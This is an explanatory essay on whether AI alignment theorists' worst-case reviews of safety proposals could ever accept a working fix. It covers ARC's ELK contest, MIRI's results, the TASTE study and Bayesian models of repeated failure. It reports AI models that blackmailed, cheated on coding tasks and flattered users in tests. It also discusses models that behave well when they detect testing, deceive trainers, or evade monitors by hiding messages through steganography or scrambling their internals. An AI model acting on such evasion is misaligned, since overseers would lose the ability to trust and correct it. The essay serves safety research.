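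Demski suspected that Turner had noticed a bias in how people play the game. They may treat counterexamples as knockdown arguments and forget to return to an abandoned idea when the alternatives also turn out to have problems. Turner largely agreed, and said the criticism applied to the game as Turner remembered people playing it, not to an ideal version.

Demski also guessed that Turner's main point was that experiments can resolve some of the uncertainty, and Turner confirmed it. Demski said that if a breaker uncovers a testable assumption, the builder can respond by testing it. But Demski admitted to a bias against such evidence, because it is hard to generalise with confidence from today's systems to highly capable future ones. This takes back part of the concession, since a builder's experiment won't count for much if the breaker discounts experiments on any system that exists.

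They then disagreed about very large networks. Demski thinks a large enough network may contain, by chance and from the start, small parts that already embody the wrong goal and others that embody the right one, so training would have to distinguish between them. Turner answered that training makes the changes that improve performance fastest, so simple features develop early and shape what develops later. Turner also pointed out that a breaker could make Demski's argument against any training signal, even a hypothetical perfect one, and it would follow that no training signal is safe.

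Turner thinks the argument is bogus, while another reader thought it might be the cleanest explanation of why alignment is so hard. Their opinions alone can't settle the matter, because an argument that rules out every possible training signal could be a deep discovery or a sign that the test is broken.

Demski's own version of the test leaves some room for success and gives builders a target. Demski would consider the worry about deceptive hidden goals basically solved if somebody found a measure of simplicity that training follows and that reliably excludes networks which model their own training. Training signals that depend on what happens inside a network, as well as on its outputs, might also help. Demski says that people have tried to make the simplicity argument work and nobody has succeeded, but that it isn't obviously the wrong direction.

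### Would the search accept something that works?

Before laboratories trust a test that keeps coming back negative, they try it on a sample that they know should come back positive, which is called a positive control. To do the same for a search done on paper, somebody would give a breaker the design of a system that works, without revealing that it works, and see whether the breaker rejects it.

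Turner has proposed something close to this, using human beings as the example. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky writes that there is no known way to use rewards and sensory inputs to make an AI care about particular things in the world, rather than about the inputs and rewards themselves. Turner replies that human development does something like this every day. The genome can't describe anyone's future friends or children, and Turner thinks it probably works through fairly crude reward signals. Yet people reliably come to care about dogs, food and other people.

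A breaker who had never met a human could easily predict that this process would fail, either because a creature that learns from pleasure and pain will care only about pleasure and pain, or because it will lose its values once it discovers what the world is made of. Neither usually happens. Turner points out that children stay excited about animals after learning that animals consist of cells, and that physicists who can describe the world with quantum mechanics still care about their families. Treating either failure story as decisive would have meant rejecting a process that works.

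The main reply to Turner is that caring about something in the outside world is different from caring about the particular thing somebody chose. Human development shows that a learning process can produce values about real things, and that these values are fairly predictable. For example, parents don't worry that their child will grow up to care mainly about door hinges. But nobody chose those values in advance and then produced them. AI developers will probably need to do that, because they want an AI to have particular goals, and human development doesn't show that it is possible.

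Anyone who treats evolution as a designer has to admit that it missed its target. It selected for the spread of genes, which few people care about for its own sake. Turner answers that evolution could not have instilled this goal. On Turner's theory, a reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it, so people can't come to value something they never think about. Our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, but they learned about people and sweet food early in life and so could come to value them. If this is right, evolution's failure is a poor guide to what will happen when developers train an AI that already understands the intended goal. But this is only a theory of how values form, and even if it explains why evolution failed, it doesn't show that developers will succeed.

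Humans are also an awkward control because it isn't obvious that a good test should accept them. People strategically deceive each other and resist correction, the behaviours Christiano uses to define egregious misalignment. One reader of a recent attack on MIRI's views remarked that a single superintelligent human would probably be a disaster too. The human case therefore tests the claim that reward training can't produce concern for the outside world. It doesn't test whether the search would recognise a safe superintelligence, which can't be tested directly because no superintelligence exists.

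Researchers could still run controls on weaker systems. They might give a breaker descriptions of twenty training methods, only some of which had produced the intended behaviour in unpublished experiments, and ask which ones failed. A breaker who rejected all twenty would have an acceptance rate of zero even for methods that worked, at least on systems of that kind. One who sorted them well would have earned some trust. A defender of the worst-case standard could reasonably reply that a method may work twenty times and still fail in the worst case, but that would concede the critics' main point that a rejection under this standard is weak evidence about whether a method will work in practice.

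### The charge of unfalsifiability

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) criticizes the book by Yudkowsky and Soares, and extends the complaint from proposals on paper to evidence from real systems. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu are not neutral, because they founded the AI company Mechanize and wrote the essay to answer critics who say the company's work will destroy the world. They agree that it would be unreasonable to ask for evidence of an existing hostile superintelligence. But they argue that a theory about how training shapes an AI's motives should have testable consequences for the AIs people already train. They call a theory that makes predictions only about future superintelligences "functionally unfalsifiable".

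Millions of people use AIs every day, often in situations that never came up in training. Barnett and colleagues observe that people rarely, if ever, catch these AIs plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a chatbot's friendliness weak evidence about its goals, since its developers trained it until it acted friendly, and many different goals could produce the same behaviour. Barnett and colleagues answer that one could say this about anybody. A coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office might be generous or trying to poison everyone, but nobody seriously suspects poison without specific evidence.

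The coworker is in effect another positive control, and if we condemned everyone who brought cookies, our standard would clearly be too strict. But people trust coworkers partly because they have long experience of human beings, including how they behave when they could get away with murder, and nobody has comparable experience of AIs that could overpower humanity.

Yudkowsky and Soares think engineers can't get that experience safely. They divide AI development into a period before an AI could kill everyone and a period after. Engineers can test their methods only in the first period, but the methods have to work in the second, on the first try. On this view, no successful test can show that a fix will work in the second period. Barnett and colleagues doubt that the line is so sharp. They point out that nobody can simply switch off Microsoft, yet Microsoft can't wipe out humanity, and they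 expect AIs to spend time in the same middle range, where people can notice problems and correct them. Slow progress would make the early tests more relevant, but it wouldn't remove the problem, because there would still be a first time when an AI could wipe out humanity if it tried.

The best published reply is S.K.'s, in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, and it concerns what the good behaviour of current AIs can show. S.K. points out that no known model can survive without people or take over the world, so a model would gain nothing by destroying humanity. S.K. adds that the leading models probably know when someone is testing them. An AI with dangerous goals and enough understanding of its situation would then behave much like one with good goals. If so, the absence of murderous plots is like the absence of short fish in Eddington's net, and Barnett and colleagues are relying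 on a test that couldn't detect the danger.

A commenter on Barnett and colleagues' essay argues that some dangerous behaviour may not appear until AIs are very capable. If a person can work out how an AI might deceive its trainers, the commenter says, that is reason enough to worry that a superhuman AI could do the same, even if current ones can't. This seems a good reason for concern, but a much weaker reason to be very confident that the behaviour will occur, as Yudkowsky and Soares are.

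Yudkowsky and Soares do cite some evidence from current systems. Their supplement lists AIs that blackmailed people in tests, cheated on coding tasks, flattered users excessively or encouraged their delusions, and presents these cases as what one would expect if AIs have alien drives. Barnett and colleagues reply that all of these are recognisably human failings. S.K. counters that several models showed a strange fixation on spirals, which is harder to describe as human, and adds that human-like drives wouldn't be very reassuring, given what humans have done.

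If bad behaviour counts in favour of the theory, good behaviour has to count against it at least a little, though the two effects needn't be equally large. Suppose a theory of alien drives gives a 20 percent chance that a certain strange behaviour will appear in current models, and a rival theory gives it a 5 percent chance. Seeing the behaviour multiplies the odds of the alien theory over its rival by four, and not seeing it multiplies them by 0.80/0.95, or about 0.84. So Yudkowsky and Soares can consistently treat friendliness as weak evidence against the theory and blackmail as stronger evidence for it, but they can't treat friendliness as no evidence. A long run of varied situations in which strange behaviour could have appeared but didn't should gradually lower their confidence.

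Some defenders of MIRI argue that a theory can predict an outcome without predicting the steps that lead to it. In the discussion under *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, one participant gave the example of Stockfish, a chess program whose moves no human can predict, though anyone can predict that it will win. Similarly, chemists can often predict the stable result of a reaction when they can hardly observe the intermediate stages. A critic accepted the chemical example but replied that chemists have strong theory and a great deal of evidence that reactions settle into an equilibrium. The critic had yet to see a compelling reason to expect any particular end state after people build AI with human-level general abilities. Confidence in Stockfish also rests on evidence, because it has beaten strong opponents in a huge number of games. MIRI has no such record for superintelligence. It could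 partly make up for this by saying in advance which behaviour in weaker systems would count against its theory, and by how much.

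## Whether the search has ever returned a positive verdict

Some critics think the theorists would never accept a fix, a claim that can be checked against the many proposals those theorists have judged. ARC once invited the public to submit fixes for a single problem, published its test in advance and paid for the entries that passed. Researchers at and around MIRI have also announced solutions to several problems they had set themselves.

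### The diamond and the camera

ARC's eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) problem starts with an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and traps too complicated for anybody to follow. One part of the AI, the predictor, forecasts what the camera will show after a series of actions. People then pick the actions that lead to a video with the diamond still in place. In the version retold in Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), a thief takes the diamond and tapes a photograph of it to the lens, so the forecast video still appears to show the diamond in place. But the predictor had to take the photograph into account to get the video right, so its internal state probably contains the information that the diamond is gone. ARC wants a way to extract that information.

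The natural approach is to train a reporter, another part of the AI that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People supply answers for many videos, and training favours reporters that match them. ARC hopes to get a direct translator, which reports the predictor's conclusions in human terms. Training could just as well produce a human simulator, which answers with whatever a person watching the video would believe. The two give the same answers on every video that people judge correctly, but if people ever misjudge a video, the human simulator matches their answers better.

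ARC had rejected about a dozen of its own strategies before it asked for help. One was to penalise complicated reporters. A direct translator only has to look up what the predictor has already computed, while a human simulator has to model a person's thinking, so the penalty ought to favour the honest reporter. ARC's counterexample was a predictor that represents the room atom by atom. Translating that representation into statements about diamonds might be more complicated than imitating a person.

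Another strategy is to connect the reporter to a completely different predictor. If it still gives sensible answers, it probably isn't reading either predictor, just as a supposed Chinese interpreter who fluently translates a Japanese recording was making up the translations all along. ARC replied that a human simulator could pass this test by memorising what its own predictor looks like and giving nonsense answers when connected to any other.

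### The rules and the results

The contest ran in January and February 2022. ARC published a list of the assumptions behind its counterexamples, and a winning strategy had to work even if all of them were true at once. Entrants could instead argue that some of the assumptions were impossible or contradicted each other. A proposal could win without solving ELK, as long as ARC couldn't break it without adding a new assumption. Later entries also had to survive any new counterexamples ARC posted in the comments.

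The assumptions are harsh. The predictor's model of the world can be arbitrarily larger than the human one, and working out what a person will believe can be far easier than working out the truth. Once somebody has tampered with the camera, later observations might never reveal it. ARC also had little interest in better cameras or extra sensors, because it wanted a method that works when nobody can prevent tampering. It could therefore reject a fix that would have protected most real vaults.

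According to its *ELK prize results*, the Alignment Research Center received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions, worth $274,000 in all.

| Award | What the entry had to do | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $50,000 | Be new to ARC, and either look very promising or need a new idea to break it | None above $20,000 |
| $5,000 to $20,000 | Survive every counterexample listed so far | 32 |
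| $1,000 | Contain a good idea, though a known or readily available counterexample broke it | 24 |

The judges awarded about one prize for every six proposals, so they did not reject everything. The size of the prize also varied with their opinion of the idea. *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), reports that eight people shared $70,000 in the first round, with individual awards ranging from $5,000 to $20,000. Holden Karnofsky would have received another $15,000 but couldn't take it because he was on ARC's board.

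### How the winning entries broke

The largest group of winning proposals would reward the reporter when its answers helped a second AI do a task, most often guessing the predictor's internal activity. A direct translator should help more than a human simulator, because its answers contain real information about what is happening in the vault, while a human simulator only repeats what the video suggests.

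ARC showed that the simplest versions could fail through steganography, which means hiding messages in ordinary-looking text. A reporter could choose between "yes", "yes, it is" and "it's still there" as a code to pass the helper the information it needs, so its answers would be useful but still dishonest. ARC thought a loophole of this kind was nearly always available, so it gave entries with this weakness only an honourable mention.

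Better entries stopped the reporter from hiding a message in its individual answers. Some allowed only a few possible answers, and others required the answers to agree with one another, so that the reporter couldn't make up each one separately. ARC's counterexample was a reporter that invents an entire world consistent with the video and hides its message in the choice of world. More than one world can fit the video because the camera can't check every detail, especially if somebody might have tampered with it. ARC admitted that there may be no practical way for a reporter to do this. It counted the possibility as a substantial new pessimistic assumption, and gave the entries prizes for forcing it to make one.

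Sam Marks, who won $20,000 in the first round, proposed requiring the reporter to be continuous. In a series of thefts, for example, the thief might raise a screen showing fake footage in front of the camera. The screen takes a second to go up in the first theft and half as long in each one after that, until in the tenth it goes up between two frames and the camera misses it. The ninth and tenth thefts are almost identical, so a direct translator would describe them in nearly the same way, but a human simulator would switch from "the diamond is gone" to "the diamond is safe". Developers could therefore penalise a reporter whose answers change sharply when the predictor's state has barely changed.

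ARC's counterexample was a predictor that stores its information as sentences. Adding the word "not" hardly changes the stored text but reverses its meaning, so an honest reporter's answers would have to change sharply. ARC considered asking for a smoother predictor, but wasn't sure that a smooth way of representing the world exists in general. Even in simple physics, a slight change in a ball's momentum can put it somewhere quite different a few seconds later.

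Both rejections depend on a predictor or reporter invented for the purpose. ARC's answer to a third proposal does too. That proposal was to compress the predictor's state until it could no longer reveal what a person would believe, then show the compressed state to the reporter. ARC described a compression scheme that defeats this by simulating a human, but said it wasn't clear that any computer could carry out the scheme. ARC also agreed that the proposal "really does seem to make a bad reporter's job harder".

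### What a prize meant

The contest refutes the crudest version of the critics' claim. ARC distinguished better proposals from worse ones, and people with no connection to ARC passed its published test. But passing meant that ARC had to think of a new objection, and it had thought of one for every family of winning proposals it described. ARC judged none of the proposals to be a solution, and no award reached the amount reserved for the most promising ideas.

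The acceptance rate depends heavily on what counts as acceptance. About 16 percent of the 197 proposals met the standard "this beats everything we have thought of so far", and apparently none met the standard "we can't break this". Nobody knows whether any of them would have worked, either in ARC's worst case or in an ordinary trained model, so nobody knows whether the proposals were bad or the second standard was impossible to meet.

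ARC was surprised by how much the entries converged. Most of them explored approaches it had already considered. If nearly 200 proposals from outside produced few new ideas, ARC probably hadn't overlooked anything obvious, which partly answers the charge that a small group lacked imagination. But the entrants had all read ARC's long report first, and its vocabulary of predictors, reporters and human simulators may have steered them towards the same ideas. Giving them only the diamond and the camera would have been a fairer test of independence.

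A success at ARC might not have impressed MIRI either, even though many people find ARC's standard absurdly strict. Soares objected that the approach assumes an AI gains its abilities gradually through training. If its abilities suddenly leap ahead, the reporter may no longer understand its concepts just when people most need to read them. A reporter that kept up would itself have to be extremely capable, and developers would then need a way to keep it honest. Soares, one of the leading pessimists, thought ELK mostly assumed the hard part of alignment away, so a solution would have left him almost as worried as before.

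### What became of ELK

In April 2022, after about nine months of work, Mark Xu of ARC assessed the state of the problem in a passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes. He thought ARC had mostly ruled out a solution by some simple trick but had not run into anything like a core obstruction. He gave about a one-in-three chance of a complete solution in the worst case. Xu concluded little more from the broken proposals than that the problem wasn't easy, which is a much more modest conclusion than MIRI draws from its own failures.

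ARC has since announced neither a solution nor a proof that there isn't one, and has moved to a different question. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor's account, suggests one reason for the change. The visitor found ELK philosophically sensible but had trouble imagining concrete experiments on current models. *Competing with sampling* (Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues, 2025) credits ARC's fastest progress in years to the more specific goal of understanding a neural network's outputs better than one could by running it on random inputs.

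If a model does something catastrophic once in a billion uses, a million tests on random inputs will almost certainly miss it. ARC wants to estimate the rate from the network's internal workings instead, and then train the model until the estimate is low enough. Under its conjectured "matching sampling principle", such estimates can always be at least as good as sampling for the same effort, averaged over random networks of a given design. Mike Winer of ARC reported in June 2026 that ARC has an algorithm that beats sampling for one simple type of network. Trained networks are harder because training gives them structure that random ones lack, and Winer writes that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to use that structure.

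One of the contest's counterexamples still matters to this plan, although a count of verdicts would list it only as another failure. Several entrants hoped to recognise a human simulator by looking for signs of human-like reasoning inside it. ARC answered that a reporter might scramble its own workings so thoroughly that nobody could detect those signs. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so that efficient inspection reveals nothing except its inputs and outputs. If that could happen to an AI, studying the finished network would be hopeless in the worst case. ARC therefore now intends to watch the network during training and record each new piece of structure as it forms.

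Mechanistic anomaly detection, the part of the present agenda closest to ELK, aims to learn why a model normally does well and to raise an alarm if it ever does well for a different reason. For example, the camera normally shows a diamond because the diamond is there, but on one occasion it might show one because of a photograph. Winer writes that nobody has managed to turn this hope into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that it is "mostly on the back burner". Four years after the contest, ARC has made measurable progress on a related problem but has largely set the original one aside.

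The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has also made its current work easier to judge. In *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*, Hilton (2025) recommended three posts by David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, that examine where the plan might fail. ARC has also launched another contest, with AIcrowd, to improve its estimates for random networks. Anyone can compare an estimate with the network's actual behaviour, so entrants no longer have to persuade ARC that it can't describe a scenario in which their proposal fails.

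Christiano returned to lead ARC in 2026 after working for the US government. In *Returning to ARC*, he gives ARC about a 10 percent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AIs make its researchers' labour obsolete. He calls the plan a "specific and falsifiable technical bet" and thinks that if it fails, ARC may well find out within six to twelve months. The 10 percent isn't comparable with his earlier estimate of 25 to 50 percent for finding a strategy that looks as if it works, because both the goal and the time available have changed. He also thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence, according to *Paul Christiano*, an interview published in November (Patel, 2026).

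### Problems that theorists declared solved

MIRI and its collaborators have sometimes answered a question they posed and moved on. The clearest case is logical uncertainty, one of the main topics in MIRI's 2014 technical agenda. Ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner already knows everything that follows from its beliefs, so a computer can't use it to guess whether a very distant digit of pi is a 7 before there is time to calculate that digit.

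In April 2016, Soares announced that MIRI had split the problem in two and could solve each half alone. It had one method for learning statistical patterns, such as that about a tenth of the digits seem to be 7s, and another for respecting logical relationships, such as that exactly one of two statements must be true, but neither method did both. Five months later, *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues, presented a method that does both.

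Garrabrant and colleagues treated probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a mathematical statement pays one dollar if the statement is true, so a price of 30 cents means a probability of 30 percent. They required that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy and a limit on its losses could make unlimited profits from these prices. Suppose the market kept pricing "this digit is a 7" at 50 cents. A trader could sell a share for every digit and get steadily richer, so a market that meets the requirement has to settle on the right price. They constructed an algorithm that meets it, and proved that its probabilities eventually become consistent with each other and reflect every pattern that an efficient trader could exploit. The algorithm is much too slow for practical use.

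Outsiders accepted logical induction more readily than MIRI's earlier results. A conference on reasoning and knowledge published a shortened version of the paper in 2017. Open Philanthropy's reviewers had been unimpressed by MIRI's work in 2016. When Open Philanthropy made a larger grant in 2017, its stated reasons included a very positive review of logical induction by a leading machine learning researcher.

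The grain-of-truth problem is older and comes from game theory. A player who learns by Bayes' rule starts with a list of strategies the other players might be using, each with a probability. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that players in a repeated game will learn to play close to a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody gains by changing strategy alone, as long as everyone's list includes the strategies the others actually use. Such a list is hard to write for players who reason about each other. A player who considers every strategy on a list is usually more complicated than any strategy on it, so two such players' lists tend to leave out each other's strategies.

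In *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016), Jan Leike and two MIRI researchers, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein, described a list that contains every computable strategy and the strategies of players who reason perfectly about the list itself. The list relies on an imaginary device that predicts what programs will do, including programs that consult the device. When giving any definite answer would make that answer false, the device answers at random. No computer can reproduce the device exactly, but a program can approximate it more and more closely. A major conference on uncertainty in AI accepted the paper.

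In 2014, Mihály Bárász, Christiano, Yudkowsky and three others asked whether two programs that can read each other's code could safely cooperate in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Earlier researchers had suggested a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. This works, but the program would defect against a copy with one extra space in its code.

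*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) describes a program called FairBot, which cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Two FairBots will cooperate with each other, even though each first needs a proof about the other. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic which says that if a formal system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, the system can prove the statement itself. Here the statement is that both FairBots cooperate. If it were provable, each FairBot would find the proof and cooperate, which would make the statement true. The system can prove this, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove that both cooperate. Both FairBots then find that proof and cooperate. Nobody can exploit FairBot as long as its proofs are sound, because it never cooperates without a proof that the other player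 will. A workshop at a large AI conference accepted a version of this work in 2014, and in 2019 the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* published Andrew Critch's extension to programs that can search only a limited number of proofs.

### Whether any of them removed a danger

These three results concern how ideal reasoners should guess, learn and bargain, and none of them prevents a specific way that an AI could harm people. MIRI worked on such questions because its researchers thought nobody could design a safe AI without understanding them, but a complete answer to all three would do nothing to stop an AI from disabling its shutdown button.

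Quantilizers come closer. Taylor proposed them in *Quantilizers* (2016) to make an AI optimise less hard. In the happiness story, the AI optimises too hard, always finding the plan that scores highest on a faulty goal. A quantilizer starts with a distribution of ordinary plans, such as those a person might come up with, ranks them by score, and picks at random from, say, the best 1 percent.

Because the quantilizer picks from the best hundredth of ordinary plans, it is at most a hundred times as likely to choose any particular plan as the ordinary distribution was. If one ordinary plan in a million ends in catastrophe, the quantilizer's chance of catastrophe is at most one in 10,000, however badly the developers specified the goal. In general, picking from the best fraction q of plans multiplies the expected harm by at most 1/q, and Taylor proved that no other rule with the same guarantee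 scores higher.

That is a theorem about a dangerous failure mode, so it doesn't depend on anyone judging whether a story sounds plausible, but it is only a partial fix. Somebody has to supply ordinary plans that are safe enough, and an AI limited to the best of them won't do anything much cleverer than people already might. The guarantee also weakens quickly if the AI makes a series of separate choices. With q at 1 percent, three choices in a row could multiply the risk by up to 100³, or a million, so if the original risk of catastrophe was one in a million, the theorem would no longer guarantee any safety. Taylor called quantilizers a "safer alternative", and an agenda that she, Yudkowsky and two colleagues published later in 2016 still listed this kind of mild optimisation as an open problem.

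The critics' objection therefore still holds, but more narrowly. Theorists announce success mostly on mathematical questions, and MIRI has never announced that a fix removes one of the failure modes it considers central. The best candidates for an exception are the corrigibility proposals that meet many of the 2015 requirements in a formal model. People outside MIRI made most of those claims, and MIRI's leaders haven't endorsed them.

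Critics can take this as a sign of bias, but the problems that were solved also each had an exact success condition that anyone could check. Readers can verify a theorem about traders without trusting Garrabrant's judgement. ELK had no such condition, so no entry, however good, could have been confirmed in this way. The shutdown problem had one, or nearly did, so MIRI's failure to solve it is more informative than the ELK contest's lack of a winner.

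Even this comparison is a little unfair to the shutdown problem. Garrabrant and colleagues themselves chose the condition about traders as part of their solution, after MIRI had spent years trying other ways to state what it wanted. Soares and colleagues wrote down their five requirements before they had a design that met them. A researcher who can revise the question until it has a good answer will succeed more often than one who can't. Some later corrigibility papers have in effect begun to revise the question, as Thornley did by asking for an agent that never compares a short life with a long one.

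Any list of solved problems also involves some selection. MIRI's 2014 agenda listed logical uncertainty alongside decision theory, corrigibility and the learning of human values, and none of those three has had a comparable success. The record shows that this group could recognise an exact solution, but not how often it would recognise a working fix that nobody can prove correct.

### How well experts agree about proposals on paper

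Without a proof, the verdict is an opinion, and experts' opinions of safety research differ a great deal. Baig, Joren and Benton measured this in *TASTE* (2026) while building a test of whether AI models can judge research proposals. They recruited ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for experimental projects in answer to questions such as how to anticipate attacks that an evaluation's designers haven't thought of. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

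Before the discussions, when a researcher preferred one of two proposals, a researcher from the other pair agreed 53 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected by chance. After the discussions, Baig and colleagues found 49 percent agreement across all the revised judgements, but 68 percent when they counted only those in which the researcher reported strong confidence.

The final test included only confident judgements in which the two scores differed by at least two points. That left 92 pairs of proposals, and another expert would agree with the label an estimated 77 percent of the time. These were the clearest cases, and agreement on a typical pair is much lower.

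In 17 percent of the disagreements in the recorded discussions, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9 percent one didn't know about relevant earlier work. Discussion can correct both problems. The most common cause, at 23 percent, was different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise or how future AIs would behave. Another 21 percent came from weighing importance, novelty and practicality differently. The argument between Turner and Demski about reward training was about facts, and discussion didn't settle it either.

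The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, matched the labels 60 percent of the time, up from 48 percent when it reasoned for less time. Nearly all the others were statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, though they were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents. Some models changed their stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points when Baig and colleagues swapped the order of the two proposals. With only 92 pairs, differences of a few points between models mean very little. Baig and colleagues think future models could catch up with people, but none of the models they tested looks ready to take over the breaker's job and give more reliable verdicts than people do.

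These numbers don't transfer directly to ARC's contest. The researchers in *TASTE* were judging whether a project was worth doing, which is a vaguer question than whether a particular design has a flaw. A commenter on *TASTE* calculated that they also had only about ten minutes to read and discuss each proposal, which is hardly enough for a considered opinion. ARC's judges had been thinking about one problem for months, and could show everyone the counterexample behind each decision. Still, they conceded that they had made many fuzzy judgement calls, applied slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest and no doubt made plenty of mistakes. Agreement among experts also doesn't guarantee accuracy, since they may all share a false assumption.

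Unreliable judgement matters more under a worst-case standard, because a single objection is enough to reject a design. Suppose five reviewers examine a design that would work, and each independently has a 75 percent chance of passing it. The design gets through 24 percent of the time if any reviewer can veto it, and 90 percent of the time if a majority decides. The veto is better at stopping bad designs. If each reviewer has a 25 percent chance of passing a design that would fail, all five will pass it about once in a thousand times, while a majority will pass it about once in ten. Real reviewers' mistakes overlap, so the differences would be smaller in practice. But a group that is mainly afraid of approving something fatal has good reason to choose the veto, even though it will then reject most of the designs that would have worked.

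## How far a run of failures should change one's belief

A group that rejects most good designs will collect a long list of failures whether alignment is hard or easy. A simple model shows how strongly such a list supports the view that alignment is hard, and which facts about the search affect the strength of that evidence.

### Two worlds and twenty failures

A simple model has two worlds, one easy and one hard. In the easy world, each attempt at a fix has probability p of producing one that works, independently of the other attempts. The search accepts a working fix with probability a, called the acceptance rate. In the hard world, no attempt produces a working fix. In both worlds, the search rejects every fix that doesn't work.

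An attempt in the easy world counts as a success only if the fix works and the search accepts it, which has probability pa. It counts as a failure with probability 1 − pa, and n attempts in a row all count as failures with probability (1 − pa)^n. In the hard world, n failures in a row are certain. The likelihood ratio in favour of the hard world is therefore

1 / (1 − pa)^n.

Suppose p is 0.1 and twenty attempts have failed. If the search accepts every working fix, the ratio is 1/0.9^20, or about 8.2. Someone who initially thought the two worlds equally likely should now be 89 percent sure of the hard one. If the search accepts only one working fix in ten, the ratio is about 1.2, and the same person should be 55 percent sure. If it accepts none, the ratio is 1, and the failures should not change that person's belief.

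The formula depends on p and a only through their product. Researchers who rarely think of a good fix and reviewers who rarely accept one will produce the same record, so one can't tell from the record which group is at fault. More attempts can make up for either weakness as long as the product isn't zero. With p and a both at 0.1, about 210 failures produce the ratio that a perfect search reaches after 20.

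Elliott Sober has used this kind of comparison to examine the slogan that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. In one example, biologists look for fossils of intermediate forms to learn whether two species share an ancestor. Suppose that intermediates certainly existed if the species are related, and had an even chance of existing if they aren't. Suppose also that if intermediates existed, the biologists have a 1 percent chance of finding a fossil of one. Finding a fossil would double the odds of a common ancestor, while finding none would favour separate ancestry by a factor of only 1.005. So the slogan is strictly false unless the search had no chance of finding anything, but it is nearly true when that chance is small.

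Scientists sometimes treat an absence as evidence even when they had little reason to find it surprising. Brewer's *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?* defends this practice in the study of the Earth's distant past, arguing that it gives researchers a framework for investigating related hypotheses. Similarly, each failed fix may suggest what to study next, even if the whole series barely changes the odds that alignment is hard.

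### Attempts that repeat one another

The formula assumes the attempts are independent. If the twenty attempts are variations on four ideas, and all the variations on an idea work or fail together, then n is 4, and the ratio falls from 8.2 to about 1.5 even with a perfect search.

MIRI's early work on the shutdown button is weaker evidence than the number of failed fixes suggests, because the first three failed for the same reason and so count as roughly one idea. Utility indifference counts as a second, and together the two give a likelihood ratio of about 1.2.

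But a shared cause also makes the failures more informative about similar fixes. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that no fix in a certain family works, such as the family of fixes that adjust an AI's score for shutting down. If some fix in the family does work, each variant has a 10 percent chance of working. The first variant tried therefore has a 5 percent chance. After twenty variants have failed, the chance that nothing in the family works has risen from 50 to 89 percent, and the twenty-first variant has only about a 1 percent chance of working. A fix from a different family, with the same starting odds and no cause of failure in common, still has a 5 percent chance.

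The theorists can therefore be right to dismiss the next proposal of a familiar kind without having grounds to be much more pessimistic about alignment in general. To extend the pessimism to other kinds of proposal, they have to show that the cause of the failures is present there too. Thornley's theorems provide part of that argument, and they hold regardless of how many designs anyone has tried.

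### A search that may be unable to succeed

A fair chance that the theorists' search would reject every working fix weakens the argument nearly as much as proof that it would.

Let q be the probability that the search can accept nothing, and suppose that otherwise it accepts every working fix. In the easy world, there are two ways to get n failures. The search may be unable to accept anything, which has probability q, or it may be sound and the researchers may be unlucky, which has probability (1 − q)(1 − p)^n. The ratio becomes

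1 / [q + (1 − q)(1 − p)^n].

As n grows, the part due to bad luck shrinks towards zero, but q stays the same. The denominator is never less than q, so the ratio never exceeds 1/q, however many attempts fail. The same limit holds if a sound search accepts only some of the working fixes.

| Probability that the search can accept nothing | Ratio after 20 failures | Ratio after 100 failures | Upper limit |
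|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.2 | about 38,000 | none |
| 1% | 7.7 | 99.7 | 100 |
| 10% | 4.8 | 10.0 | 10 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

At q = 0.5, the first twenty failures raise the ratio to 1.8, and eighty more raise it only to 2. The failures are also evidence that the search is broken. For someone who starts with even odds on both questions, twenty failures raise the probability of the hard world and the probability of a broken search to 64 percent each, and further failures cannot raise either above two thirds.

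If the search accepted even one fix already known to work, q would fall to zero and the twenty old failures would again be worth 8.2. The previous section's evidence about which proposals theorists have accepted therefore matters more than another rejected proposal.

The same limit applies to other long runs of agreeing results. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) discusses calculations that give a tiny probability of some catastrophe, such as an accident at the Large Hadron Collider. Such a probability assumes that the argument behind it is sound. If the argument's chance of containing a mistake is far larger than the probability it gives, that probability is a poor guide to the actual risk. The ratio of 38,000 in the table similarly assumes that the search works. Even a 1 percent chance that the search is broken lowers the ratio to 99.7.

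Software testers have the opposite problem when a program passes every test. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) points out that the program may be very reliable, or the procedure for deciding whether a test has failed may be missing real failures. The paper concludes that assessors need additional evidence to rule out pessimistic explanations like the second.

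Air France flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, and four searches failed to find the wreckage. In one of them, ships listened for the two sonar beacons attached to the flight recorders. Stone and colleagues (2014) report in *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* that the wreckage lay in an area these ships had covered thoroughly. A second beacon guards against a random fault in one, but both had apparently failed, so listening could not have found the plane wherever it was.

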